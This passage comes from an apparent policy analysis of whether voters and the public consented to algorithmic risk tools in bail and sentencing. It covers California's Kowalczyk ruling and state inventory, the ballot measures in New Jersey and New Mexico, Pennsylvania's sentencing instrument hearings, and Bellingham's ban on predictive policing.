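*Humphrey* left open when judges could refuse bail altogether. The California Supreme Court answered that question in April 2026 in *In re Kowalczyk* (S277910), the case of the homeless man whom a judge had jailed over a purchase with a found credit card. Voters had approved or amended both of the state constitution's bail provisions. One guarantees bail except for capital crimes, violent or sexual felonies where release would probably lead to great bodily harm, and felonies where the accused has threatened such harm and would probably carry out the threat. Voters added the other in 2008 through Proposition 9, a victims' rights measure. It provides that a person "may" be released on bail and makes public safety a primary consideration.

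San Mateo County's prosecutors argued that "may" gave judges wider power to refuse bail. The court disagreed, partly because the official title and summary given to voters in 2008 mentioned bail only twice and never discussed when judges could deny it. The court would not infer from those materials that voters had given up a right dating from 1849.

*Kowalczyk* also helps settle an old dispute about Senate Bill 10. Under the ruling, judges could not have used the law's catch-all ground to jail someone without bail for an ordinary nonviolent offense. The hypothetical defendant's motorcycle charge involved no violence or threat, so he could not be held on that ground, however high his score. The score can still influence his conditions of release. Justice Joshua Groban noted in a separate opinion that judges can use GPS tracking, home detention and court reminders for people they cannot detain.

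Kowalczyk's case shows how hard it can be to tell what effect a risk score had on a judge's decision. San Mateo was a pilot county, and his score was in the highest category. But in the Supreme Court's account, the trial judge's reasons were Kowalczyk's criminal record and doubts about whether he would come to court, not the score. The judge might have ignored the score, or might have seen it as confirming what the record already suggested.

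### Did officials bypass the voters?

Legislators arguably circumvented the vote. They funded the pilots while the referendum was pending, then used a budget act to take the tools statewide the year after voters rejected a law that relied on them. Article II of the state constitution exempts spending on the state's usual expenses from referendums, so opponents probably could not have forced another vote. Courts must pass at least 70% of their allocation to local pretrial providers, which are usually probation departments. Critics on the left who had helped defeat the law thus saw the state fund two things they disliked about it, the risk tools and probation's role in pretrial services.

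On the other side of the argument, voters decided whether one statute would take effect, and the ballot title and summary did not mention an algorithm. A "no" vote left counties free to keep using the scores they already had. The later program dropped the parts of Senate Bill 10 that let a risk label alone determine an outcome. Judges make the release decisions, people can still buy a bond, and elected legislators vote on the program's funding every year.

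The second case is legally stronger. The reasoning in *Kowalczyk* also supports it, since a court that would not read an unstated repeal into Proposition 9 would be unlikely to read an unstated ban on risk tools into Proposition 25. This defends officials against the charge that they disobeyed the voters, but it doesn't show that voters agreed to the tools. California did not put that question to voters separately in 2020 and has not done so since.

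The public still has some say, but less over the details. The repeal ended the Judicial Council's work on draft rules that civil rights groups had commented on. Local courts now choose their own tools, and most counties develop their programs through groups of court leaders, probation staff, sheriffs, prosecutors and public defenders. Some pilot courts held public forums and posted fliers in jails, but mainly to explain the program.

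The Judicial Council webcasts its meetings and publishes its agendas. In spring 2025 it invited comments on a new pretrial release form, but not on that year's report about the whole program, because it considered the report "within the Judicial Council's purview to approve without circulation." The same document recorded no policy implications and no alternatives. A resident who objected to the PSA could still write to a legislator, speak to a county official or use the published validations to argue that the tool did not work, but none of these would oblige a court to respond.

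### Gaps in the state's list of automated systems

Californians can consult an official inventory of the government's high-risk automated systems, but it leaves out pretrial scores. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the state's technology department to list these systems every year. Its definition covers scores from statistical models that help officials make decisions with legal effects, including in criminal justice. The PSA appears to fit this definition, but the law covers only state agencies. It expressly excludes the judicial branch, and its list of covered bodies does not include county probation departments.

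The first inventory listed no high-risk systems. The second, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six in use. The department surveyed 182 agencies; 175 replied and seven received exceptions. Three of the systems help the prison and parole authorities assess people. Two others monitor exams and detect AI-written work at California State University, and one looks for fraud in unemployment claims.

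One of the prison tools, the California Static Risk Assessment, uses age, gender and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release to parole. People with the top score cannot join certain programs that let prisoners serve time in the community, and they face stricter parole supervision. Anyone who disputes an automated score must appeal to the county that reported their criminal record, because the prison department cannot change the score. How people can challenge a score is a question of throughput legitimacy. The inventory describes the process for this tool, but no equivalent state list describes how to challenge a pretrial score in each county.

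KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the prison system had used COMPAS, one of the tools the state listed as high-risk, for at least a decade, including the year in which the state reported no high-risk systems. The technology department attributed the change in reporting to closer questioning of agencies. But each agency still judges its own systems, and six that first reported high-risk systems later decided that theirs did not qualify.

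Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, researchers at UCLA and Georgetown, criticized this arrangement in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law*. When they requested the data behind the first inventory, they received a spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency. They also named two missing systems, one that affects home care for disabled people and one that predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance. The department's second-year interviews partly address their complaint that nobody checked. But the department interviewed only agencies that had reported a system, so it would have missed any that wrongly answered "no."

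Their broader objection is that disclosure laws accept the use of these systems and then build a bureaucracy around them. California's pretrial program gives that argument some support, since the 2019 disclosure law came before the tools spread to every court. But the program also shows the value of disclosure, because outsiders know only from the published validations that new arrests in the pilot counties were more common than the national figures suggest. Senate Bill 1248 would have gone further than disclosure by barring state employees from relying on an automated system as the sole basis for a decision, but it died in the appropriations process in May 2026.

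## New Jersey and New Mexico: voters who approved detention based on risk

Before California voted on pretrial release, voters in New Jersey in 2014 and New Mexico in 2016 gave judges more power to jail people before trial because of what they might do if released. Courts in both states then adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), although neither ballot had mentioned a score.

### New Jersey's question in 2014

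New Jersey's constitution guaranteed bail to nearly everyone awaiting trial, so judges who wanted to hold someone set a high amount. Small amounts also kept people in jail. According to a 2023 review by New Jersey Courts, the state's judiciary, nearly 12% of the people in county jails in 2012, just over 1,500, were there because they could not post $2,500 or less.

In 2013 New Jersey's chief justice set up a committee of officials from all three branches of government, prosecutors, defense lawyers and advocacy groups. Its recommendations shaped two measures that legislators passed the next year: a resolution that put a constitutional amendment on the ballot, and a companion law to carry out the reform.

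New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 128* set the wording of the question. The question began "Do you approve amending the Constitution to allow a court to order pretrial detention" and stated that this would change the right to bail. In some situations, a court could keep someone in jail "even without a chance for the person to post bail." An interpretive statement listed the grounds for detention: a person might not return to court, might threaten someone's safety, or might obstruct the case. The statement added that the amendment would authorize the legislature to pass laws on release and detention, but it did not mention a risk assessment or a plan to stop using cash bail.

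Voters approved the amendment by 891,373 to 550,698, or 61.8% to 38.2%, according to the New Jersey Department of State's *Public Question Results* (2014). It won in all 21 counties, with support ranging from 53.6% in Hudson to 66.7% in Morris.

The ACLU of New Jersey supported the amendment, according to the local news report *Two statewide ballot questions approved*. So did the Drug Policy Alliance, a drug reform group. In its press release, *Advocates Across New Jersey Ramp Up Efforts to Support Bail Reform* (2014), it told voters that the amendment would let judges deny bail to dangerous suspects and would bring in comprehensive bail reform. Both groups backed a power to detain that many of California's reformers later treated as a reason to vote "no".

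The companion law was not on the ballot. According to WHYY's *N.J.'s Ballot Question No. 1 would fundamentally change who is eligible*, it set deadlines for trials, tied bail to the likelihood of flight, and let the courts raise fees to pay for monitoring. At least some of its provisions depended on the amendment passing. It also required courts to use a risk assessment. The law was already public, so a diligent voter could have found that requirement, but nothing on the ballot indicated it.

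### Where New Jersey uses the score

The amendment took effect on January 1, 2017, and the courts began using the PSA statewide. Police use it first. An officer can release an arrested person on a summons, which sets a court date, or ask a judicial officer for a warrant, which keeps the person in jail until a first hearing. An officer who wants a warrant takes the person's fingerprints, and software returns a preliminary score.

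The state attorney general's guidelines at first allowed officers to seek a warrant if either of the two main scores was 4 or higher. In May 2017 the attorney general lowered the cut-off to 3 and added the violence flag. A person whose higher score was 3 could therefore miss the cut-off for jail in April and meet it in June, with no change in the law or the tool.

Court staff use the score again for the first hearing, which must take place within 48 hours of booking. They combine it with the charge in a statewide grid that recommends release on a promise, one of four levels of monitoring, or no release. Charges such as murder and carjacking almost always lead to "no release", whatever the score. A violent charge combined with a violence flag does too, so a score can contribute to a recommendation to detain, unlike on the grids in Tuolumne and Calaveras counties in California. The judge still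 cannot detain anyone unless the prosecutor asks for it.

Cash bail remains legal but rare in New Jersey. Judges ordered it for 102 of 44,383 defendants in 2018, according to Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working in NJ*.

### What happened in New Jersey's jails

The main outside evaluation is *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019), from the research organization MDRC. It used records of about 1.8 million arrests from 2009 to 2017, projected the trends up to June 2016 into 2017, and compared the projection with what happened. The table shows the results for people arrested in July 2017 on indictable charges, New Jersey's equivalent of felonies.

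| Outcome | Projected without reform | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Booked into jail | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Held 3 days or more | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| Held 10 days or more | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Held 30 days or more | 13.1% | 8.5% |

More people spent a night or two in jail because nobody could pay bail at the police station anymore, but far fewer stayed for weeks. The California Policy Lab forecast similar short jail stays for people in San Francisco who would otherwise have paid bail before arraignment.

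Police also made 12.5% fewer arrests than projected that month, and nearly all of the drop was in minor charges. Newark's police were cutting back on stop-and-frisk searches around the same time, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they left out Newark's county.

The study had no comparison state, and it could not separate the effect of the score from the effects of the near-disappearance of bail, the trial deadlines and the earlier hearings, because all these changes came at once. Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, funded the study. The results cover only the first 30 days after arrest, so they do not measure missed hearings or new crimes.

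Evidence on those outcomes comes mostly from the courts. Both outcomes became slightly more common after the reform, according to WHYY's *N.J. officials finally release data on bail reform*. Alexander Shalom of the state's ACLU told Law360 that the data had "thoroughly refuted" the bail industry's prediction that crime would run rampant and no one would come to court. The small increases are evidence against that extreme prediction, but not against the milder claim that some people would miss court.

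New Jersey Courts' latest figures show a court appearance rate of 89% to 91% in the first three years and above 90% since. The share of released people charged with a new indictable offense was just under 14% from 2017 to 2019, more than 20% from 2020 to 2022, and 17.6% in 2023. Fewer than 2% a year were newly charged with one of the most serious violent or gun crimes.

Part of the later increase probably comes from slower courts. Within 22 months, 78% of cases from 2017 had ended, compared with 47% of cases from 2023, so released people had more time to be arrested again before their cases ended. The state also began deleting many low-level cases from its records, which raises the rate of new charges even if nobody behaves differently. For example, if 140 of 1,000 released people face new charges, the rate is 14%. If the state then deletes the low-level cases of 300 people, only 15 of whom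 had new charges, the rate becomes 125 in 700, or about 18%. The courts could not measure the size of this effect.

The PSA did sort people by risk. Among those released in 2023, 10.9% of people with the lowest new-arrest score were charged again, compared with 66.2% of those with the highest. The violence flag was a much weaker predictor. Of the people flagged, 20.3% faced a new violent charge, compared with 7.7% of the others, so about four in five flagged people did not.

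The reform did not narrow racial disparities in jail. Law360 reported that Black people still made up 54% of the jail population, although they are about 15% of the state's residents. Fewer Black people were in jail because the total jail population had fallen. Racial equity was not an explicit goal of the reform, and a score based on criminal records was unlikely to achieve it.

### New Mexico's deal with the bail industry

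In 2014 New Mexico's Supreme Court ruled that a judge had wrongly set a high bond based only on the charge. The court then created a task force, which recommended amending the constitution. Judges could already refuse bail for 60 days to some people with earlier felony convictions. The New Mexico Legislature's *Bail Reform Constitutional Amendment*, a list of arguments for the amendment, leaves out this power in its claim that judges had "no lawful authority" to hold a defendant known to be dangerous.

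Senator Peter Wirth, a Democrat, proposed an amendment that would widen the power to detain and bar courts from jailing people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee just because they could not pay bail. The bail industry opposed the second provision and had enough allies in the state House to block it. In February 2016, a few legislators from both parties negotiated in private with the industry's lobbyists, as Terrell reported in *Bail bond industry wins compromise on constitutional amendment* (2016).

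Terrell wrote that the deal dropped the protection for poor defendants. The compromise text, the New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution 1* (2016), made a smaller change. It kept the ban on jailing people solely for lack of money but added that a defendant who could not pay could file a motion for relief, which the court had to rule on quickly. Jailed defendants therefore had to start the process themselves. Ben Baur of the state public defender's office expected poor people to wait several days for a ruling. Wirth defended this requirement because it would stop a judge from releasing everyone with a $100 bond at once.

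The ACLU and the New Mexico Criminal Defense Lawyers Association withdrew their support but did not campaign against the amendment. The Senate approved the compromise by 36 to 0, according to New Mexico Political Report, and by October the bail industry also supported it.

Voters saw only the amendment's title, which the New Mexico Legislative Council Service's *Summary of and Arguments For & Against the Constitutional Amendment* (2016) reproduces. It described an amendment "to protect community safety by granting courts new authority to deny release on bail" to dangerous people in felony cases, while keeping the right to release for everyone who was neither dangerous nor a flight risk. The title did not mention people who could not afford bail, although the whole negotiation had been about them.

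The amendment passed by 616,887 to 90,293, or 87.2% to 12.8%, according to Ballotpedia's *New Mexico Changes in Regulations Governing Bail, Constitutional Amendment 1 (2016)*. Voters cast 804,073 ballots in that election, according to the New Mexico Secretary of State's *Official Results 2016 General* (2016). About 12% of those ballots had no valid vote on the amendment, compared with 6.7% on California's Proposition 25, but 77% of all ballots still had a "yes" vote. Voters had little reason to oppose the amendment, since its title was about protecting the community from dangerous people and the industry supported it.

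### The PSA spreads across New Mexico

Under the amendment, a prosecutor who wants someone held must ask for a hearing and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. Neither the amendment's title nor its text mentions a risk assessment. Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, began using the PSA for felony cases in June 2017. Other districts followed from about February 2020, and by December 2025, 12 of the state's 13 judicial districts used the tool.

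In the latest check on the PSA's accuracy, Severson and colleagues at the University of New Mexico measured how well it ranks people by risk, using a statistic called the area under the curve. For missed hearings, this is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who missed court had a higher score than one who did not, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The PSA reached 0.713 for missed hearings, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for new violent arrests.

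Of the people with a failure-to-appear score of 5, 50% came to court, compared with 69% in the national cases. Within the state, 79% of all released people appeared in the district around Sandoval County, compared with 65% in the district that includes Santa Fe.

The researchers began with 53,268 cases from six districts but could use only a fifth of them, from two districts, partly because some jails kept incomplete or handwritten release logs. Race was missing for 64.6% of the usable cases, and the rest included only 78 people recorded as Black, so they could not test whether the scores were equally accurate across racial groups. They still recommended keeping the tool. A 2021 study of 10,289 felony cases in Bernalillo County had found no significant difference by race, but in most of the state nobody has yet been able to check the tool for racial bias.

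### Attempts to widen detention

Later proposals in both states would have changed who could be held, not how courts calculated risk. The New Mexico Legislature's *House Joint Resolution 4* (2022), from four Republicans, would have let legislators set the conditions for denying bail. It would also have extended detention beyond felonies and allowed it for people likely to miss court. It needed voters' approval but never reached the 2022 ballot. Critics on the left had the opposite concern in 2016, when Steve Allen of the ACLU said his organization was already wary of writing preventive detention into the constitution.

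In 2023, a New Jersey bill proposed stricter detention rules for car theft. The New Jersey Institute for Social Justice, a racial justice group, defended the existing law in *Testimony Opposed to A5189 S3777* (2023). It argued that car thefts were already falling, that the law covered people with earlier convictions or open cases, and that the change could worsen racial disparities in the state's jails. It also wanted legislators to wait and study the findings of the chief justice's committee, which had met again that year and made 31 recommendations.

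### What the voters authorized

| | New Jersey, 2014 | New Mexico, 2016 | California, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 61.8% | 87.2% | 43.6% |
| Type of vote | Amendment proposed by legislators | Amendment proposed by legislators | Referendum forced by the bail industry |
| Algorithm named on the ballot | No | No | No |
| Source of the risk tool | Companion law | Courts, after the vote | The law on the ballot |
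| Cash bail | Legal, rarely used | Legal, with limits for people who cannot pay | Abolished if "yes" had won |
| Power to detain | Added for danger, flight or obstruction | Widened for danger in felony cases | Widened by the law |
| Bail industry | Predicted more crime and missed hearings | Negotiated the text, then supported it | Funded 95% of the "no" campaign |

Voters in New Jersey and New Mexico approved detention based on a forecast, since nobody can know in advance that a released person will hurt someone. Both ballots described a decision by a court, and neither let voters give judges the new power while rejecting the use of a score. A supporter of the PSA could argue that voters' approval covers the tools a judge uses to make the forecast, but people can trust a judge who hears from the defendant without trusting points based on a criminal record.

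The evidence of public consent is stronger in New Jersey than in New Mexico. New Jersey's voters expressly authorized legislators to write the rules, and the legislators had already passed a law that required a risk assessment. But voters did not decide which tool the courts would use or what threshold the attorney general would set for a warrant. New Mexico's amendment did not assign anyone to choose a tool, so the vote there is much better evidence of consent to detention hearings than to the PSA.

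The New Jersey result also weakens the explanation that Californians rejected Proposition 25 because its opponents warned that they would lose the right to bail. New Jersey voters could see on the ballot that the measure would change the right to bail, and most of them approved it. But the measure also allowed courts to detain dangerous people.

Both amendments also passed before civil rights groups turned against risk tools in 2018, and neither faced opposition from the left and the bail industry at once, as Proposition 25 did. The three votes differed in so many ways that they cannot show whether Californians would have approved a narrower question about detention, or whether New Jersey voters would have approved one that mentioned a risk score.

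## Pennsylvania's sentencing tool: what public comment changed

The New Jersey and New Mexico ballots gave voters no say over a formula's factors or cut-offs. Pennsylvania never held a vote on its risk assessment tool, but for more than four years it invited anyone to comment on successive drafts. Civil rights groups had sent similar comments on California's draft court rules, but the referendum stopped that work before it produced a final rule. Pennsylvania finished the process, so readers can compare what people asked for with what they got.

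### A mandate and five drafts

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature passed Act 95, which ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to create a risk assessment tool for judges to use at sentencing. The Commission is an 11-member legislative agency that writes the state's sentencing guidelines. According to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019), legislators wanted to curb a rising prison population by finding people who could safely receive a punishment other than prison.

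*42 Pa. Cons. Stat. § 2154.7* provides that the Commission "shall adopt" a tool, so it could not refuse. Another section of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, *Publication of guidelines for sentencing, resentencing and parole, risk assessment instrument*, requires it to publish each draft and hold public hearings 30 to 60 days later. The people it must invite include prosecutors, police, public defenders, law professors, prison wardens and trial judges, along with any other interested person or organization.

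| Draft published | Hearings | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 3 | Preliminary version |
| April 2017 | 5 | Used arrest records |
| April 2018 | 3 | Ten scales, with a detailed summary for judges |
| November 2018 | 5 | One general scale and one for violence; counted new convictions |
| July 2019 | 3 | One scale, with no risk labels for judges |

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing planned to adopt the tool on June 14, 2018, the day after the last hearing, according to its April draft, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018). Instead, it published another version that November.

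### Who spoke at the hearings

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), a study of the tool by a University of Pittsburgh researcher, reports that the Commission received more than 100 testimonies between 2017 and 2019 and that they were overwhelmingly negative. They came from academics, people who worked in the courts, local community groups and national organizations such as the AI Now Institute.

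In December 2018, speakers in Philadelphia spoke against the tool for more than two hours, and several asked legislators to repeal the mandate. WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) quotes Lorraine Haw of the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, who wanted the courts to treat everyone "as a person, not a number." Nyssa Taylor of the ACLU of Pennsylvania said it was unconstitutional for the tool to give men a point for being men. Many witnesses said the tool would reinforce racial disparities in a state that imprisoned Black people at nine times the rate of white people.

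Reverend Gregory Holston, who led the interfaith group POWER, attacked the tool's accuracy. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing had found that the tool's high-risk predictions were right 52% of the time, which Holston called "a coin flip." The Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives the underlying figures.

| Prediction | New conviction | No new conviction | Predictions that were right |
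|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11,947 | 10,967 | 52% |
| Low risk | 3,507 | 19,431 | 85% |

Overall, 34% of these people had a new conviction within three years, so about 34% of people labeled high risk at random would have had one. The tool did better than that, but it was still wrong about nearly half the people it called high risk. The Commission preferred to measure how many of the people with a new conviction the tool had called high risk, which was 77%. Both figures are correct, but Holston's is more relevant to a defendant because it shows how often the label is wrong. The 52% does not describe the people who would actually have received the label, though, because the table splits people into two nearly equal groups and that draft would have called only about 16% high risk.

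State Senator Sharif Street, a member of the Commission, told PublicSource, a Pittsburgh newsroom, that the skepticism came "from the left and right" and that the tool was "on life support, at best."

### Objections that changed the tool

The most important change was to what the tool predicted. The April 2018 draft counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them again or they went back to prison for breaking the rules of their release. Witnesses argued that arrests are a poor measure of crime and partly reflect racial profiling. By November the Commission counted only arrests that led to a conviction.

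The hearings may not have caused all of the change. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing said in its *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) that it was already removing arrests that a lower court had dismissed. But switching to convictions went further, and probably explains why the Commission's estimate of how many people would commit another crime against a person dropped from 11% to just under 5%.

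Violent crimes were hard to predict under either definition. In April 2018 the Commission had already admitted that its high-risk predictions for these crimes were not accurate enough, and it kept the violence scale only to identify people at low risk. That December it asked a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University to review the whole tool. The students advised dropping the violence scale completely, and the Commission agreed.

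The students also thought that too many people labeled high risk would not reoffend. They recommended using only the low-risk category or, failing that, raising the high-risk cut-off from 10 points to 12. The Commission kept the high-risk category but reluctantly raised the cut-off, which reduced the group from about 16% of people to less than 5%. It had originally set the cut-off at one standard deviation above the average score because it wanted a statistical rule instead of a "political/unsystematic process" of weighing one kind of error against another. But that rule also determines how many people the tool wrongly labels high risk, so using it is a choice about errors too.

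The last major change came from the Pennsylvania Bar Association, whose delegates voted unanimously to reject the tool. They added that if its purpose was to tell judges when to seek more information, judges did not need to see the score. The Commission removed the summary that earlier drafts had given judges, which included the person's score, the factors behind it, the reoffending rate for each score and the tool's accuracy.

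Hiding the score protected defendants from a damaging label, but it also removed information that a defense lawyer could have challenged in court. The Commission had designed the summary for "complete transparency". It still publishes the factors, scales and validation studies, so outsiders can examine the tool more easily than a defendant can see how it assessed them.

### Objections that did not

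The Commission kept gender in the tool, although the ACLU and the Carnegie Mellon students both wanted it removed. In the Commission's data, 35% of men were convicted again, compared with 26% of women. Without the extra point for men, the share of women classified as high risk would have risen from 7.9% to 14.0%, and the share classified as low risk would have fallen from 30.5% to 17.3%. Men's results would not have changed, because the cut-offs would have moved down by a point. The ACLU objected to the state treating the sexes differently at all, and better accuracy for women does not resolve that objection.

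The Commission left race out of the tool, along with county, which many critics saw as a stand-in for race. In *Preliminary provisions*, part of the adopted rule in the Pennsylvania Code, the Commission reported that the tool was about equally accurate across races and that any error favored Black people by underestimating their risk. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the formula itself was biased. But it depends on convictions being a fair record of who commits crimes, and Taylor objected that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods distorts that record: "It's bad data in and bad data out."

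County probation chiefs called the tool "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources", because when it recommends getting more information, probation staff usually have to write a report. The Commission estimated that the tool would recommend about 9,750 assessments a year. It asked for comments on whether to start using the tool only if the assessments were funded, but the final version came with no extra money.

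The objection to having any tool at all failed. The AI Now Institute and a New York University law center had commented twice in 2018. In a joint statement in August 2019, they acknowledged that the Commission had tried to address critics' concerns, but they still opposed the tool (AI Now Institute, 2019). The ACLU was still calling it racist that month, according to WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019).

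The Commission adopted the tool by 7 votes to 2 on September 5, 2019. A week later, 11 members of the state House introduced *House Bill No. 1799* (2019) to repeal the mandate. The bill did not become law, and the legislature did not use its power to reject the tool within 90 days.

Critics succeeded when they proposed changes that still left the Commission with a tool to adopt. Only the legislature could grant their main request, and it did not hold the hearings.

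### The final tool

The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument scores people from 0 to 18. It covers people who go to trial or plead guilty without an agreed sentence, unless their main offense is drunk driving. On the scale PublicSource described in 2018, people under 21 get 5 points, those aged 21 to 25 get 4, and older people get fewer, with none after 49. Men get 1 point. A current conviction for burglary or a weapons offense adds 2, and many other offenses add 1. A juvenile record adds 1, and past convictions add more points depending on their number and type.

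A score below 5 means low risk, and 12 or more means high risk. The hearings seem to have overlooked that a man of 25 or younger starts with at least 5 points, so he can never be rated low risk, even with no record and a minor offense. The hypothetical 22-year-old who stole a motorcycle in California would have reached the middle category on age and gender alone.

According to Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, the sentencing form does not give the judge a risk category. If the person is low or high risk, the form recommends getting additional information, usually a pre-sentence report on the person's background. Otherwise, the box for that recommendation is marked "NA".

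One judge told Pruss that colleagues might take the note as a sign of danger. They would usually be wrong, because 18% of people in the Commission's data were low risk and 4% were high risk, so about four in five notes would concern someone at low risk. The Commission wrote into the rule that it "expressly disavows" using the tool to increase punishment, but the rule is advisory and can't prevent a judge from misreading the note.

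### Why judges ignored it

Judges were supposed to start using the tool on July 1, 2020. To find out whether they did, Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, which contains Pittsburgh. She also interviewed three probation officers and four current or former Commission staff. (These add up to 22, but she gives the total as 23.) Two members of the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, one of whom had been in prison, were paid to advise her on the interview questions.

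Almost none of the judges used the tool. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". One did not believe it was in use in their county and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

Pruss found that distrust of algorithms, the usual explanation, only partly explains why judges ignored the tool. About half the judges did worry that a formula would overlook a defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But a slight majority supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process, and even enthusiasts didn't use this one. She attributes the lack of use to three features of the organizations involved.

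The first was county practice on pre-sentence reports. Some judges ordered a report after every trial, others almost never did, and none wanted to change. In many counties the reports contained little beyond what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant, so ordering more of them would rarely have changed a sentence.

Public comment contributed to the second cause. Years of opposition had led the Commission to remove the score and the risk labels. Over half the judges would have preferred different information from what remained, and one said, "Show me the math."

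The third was poor communication. Nearly all the judges misunderstood the tool in some way, and several did not know where on the form the recommendation appeared. Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* had set aside the first six months of 2020 for training, but the pandemic disrupted the sessions. One judge was attending an online training session in the background during Pruss's interview.

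Her sample was small, since only 17% of the 86 judges she approached agreed to take part, and she discloses that she has campaigned against this kind of technology. But the judges who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than those who refused, so their lack of interest is more telling. The Commission's own early analysis also found that judges ordered reports no more often than before.

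Kentucky's judges changed their bail decisions when a law recommended specific ones, but Pennsylvania's tool recommended only that a judge find out more. A supporter of risk tools could therefore argue that a stronger version might have reduced prison sentences, and that the critics prevented a useful experiment. Pruss answers that tools in other states have had small and uneven effects that tended to fade. The weak version was a partial victory for the tool's opponents. Hannah Sassaman, a community organizer in Philadelphia, said after the vote that the tool would be "considerably less damaging" than earlier drafts.

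The tool still appears to be in force. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* web page lists it without mentioning repeal, and the 2010 mandate remains in the 2026 statutes. The commission's *Reports and Publications* page also includes a study rechecking the tool's accuracy, so staff have continued to work on it.

### Did the public consent?

Commission staff told Pruss that the law required them to go ahead despite the criticism. They also acknowledged that "there has been no public support" for risk assessment at sentencing. If the testimonies reflect public opinion, Pennsylvania adopted the tool against the public's wishes.

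But about a hundred testimonies can't represent a state of about 13 million people. Supporters had little reason to attend, because the law already guaranteed them a tool. Opponents were better organized, and some were national groups. JustLeadershipUSA's *Statement From JustLeaderhipUSA On Pennsylvania Commission On Sentencing's Consideration* (2018), for instance, praised Pennsylvanians' resistance to these tools as an example for "advocates nationwide."

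The hearings were also inconvenient for most people. All 11 hearings on the 2017, April 2018 and July 2019 drafts were held in court buildings on weekdays, starting between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. In 2019, anyone who had not registered five business days ahead had to bring 30 copies of their testimony. A public defender was the only person who spoke at that year's hearing in Harrisburg.

Public comment can also come too late to affect a decision. A 2018 law required the Commission to recommend a separate pretrial tool for predicting domestic violence. The Commission's list of testimony on the tool includes both the American Bail Coalition and the ACLU of Pennsylvania, eight months before the vote on Proposition 25. Five of the eight submissions are dated March 4, 2020, and the recommendation is dated the next day.

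The testimonies are better evidence about the tool than about the public. Critics found weaknesses, including the use of arrests, and the Commission gave written reasons for rejecting some of their proposals. This improved the tool's throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open procedure. Its input legitimacy, which comes from the public having a say, came mainly through the legislators who passed the mandate in 2010, before anyone could see what the tool would look like.

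AI-generated comments could make it even harder to tell what the public thinks. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that Southern California's air pollution authority received at least 20,000 of them on a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. The authority dropped the plan, apparently partly because of the comments.

In response, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159, which was before California's legislature in March 2026. It would specify that AI systems are not a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's public records and open meeting laws. Agencies would still have to work out which comments came from people, which Weinberg sees as the bill's main practical difficulty. Requiring in-person testimony would make faking harder, but it would also exclude more people who are in prison or cannot take a weekday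 off.

Some public comments would still be useful if AI wrote them. The argument that arrests partly reflect where police look for crime is just as strong if a machine wrote it, and the Commission could check it against its own data. But the number of comments for or against a tool is evidence of public opinion only if people sent them. Someone could easily outnumber Pennsylvania's hundred or so testimonies with 20,000 generated letters in favor of the tool.

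## Other ballots on machine judgment and police technology

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission received about a hundred testimonies on its tool, while 29,075 people in Bellingham, Washington, voted in November 2021 on whether their city could use predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Bellingham's measure was almost entirely about algorithms, which the ballots on bail in California, New Jersey and New Mexico had not mentioned.

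### Bellingham bans two police technologies

People First Bellingham, a local campaign group, collected signatures for four initiatives that year. According to the Seattle television station KING 5, the second would bar the city from using predictive policing or facial recognition, or hiring others to use them on its behalf. The ACLU of Washington, which endorsed the measure, noted that it would also bar the city from keeping unlawfully acquired data or using it in court. The City Council passed a resolution urging people to vote "no".

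Maya Morales, one of the organizers, told The Front, a student newspaper, that the group wanted to protect people police often target and to let residents refuse government collection of their personal data.

Voters approved the ban by 16,630 to 12,445, or 57.2% to 42.8%, according to the Whatcom County Auditor's *November 2, 2021 General Election* (2021). MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington, reported that they approved only two of the group's four initiatives. Each initiative was a separate question, so people could support the ban without accepting the rest of the group's program, whereas Californians could not vote to end cash bail without also adopting risk scores.

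The ban covered both facial recognition, which identifies people, and predictive policing, which forecasts crime, so someone who objected to only one had to vote on both. The ACLU had been campaigning against facial recognition and welcomed the addition of predictive policing. The 57% is therefore good evidence that most voters wanted to ban the pair, but weaker evidence of what they thought about forecasts alone. The ban also applied only to the city, so it did not stop county or state bodies from using risk scores.

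### San Francisco loosens its rules

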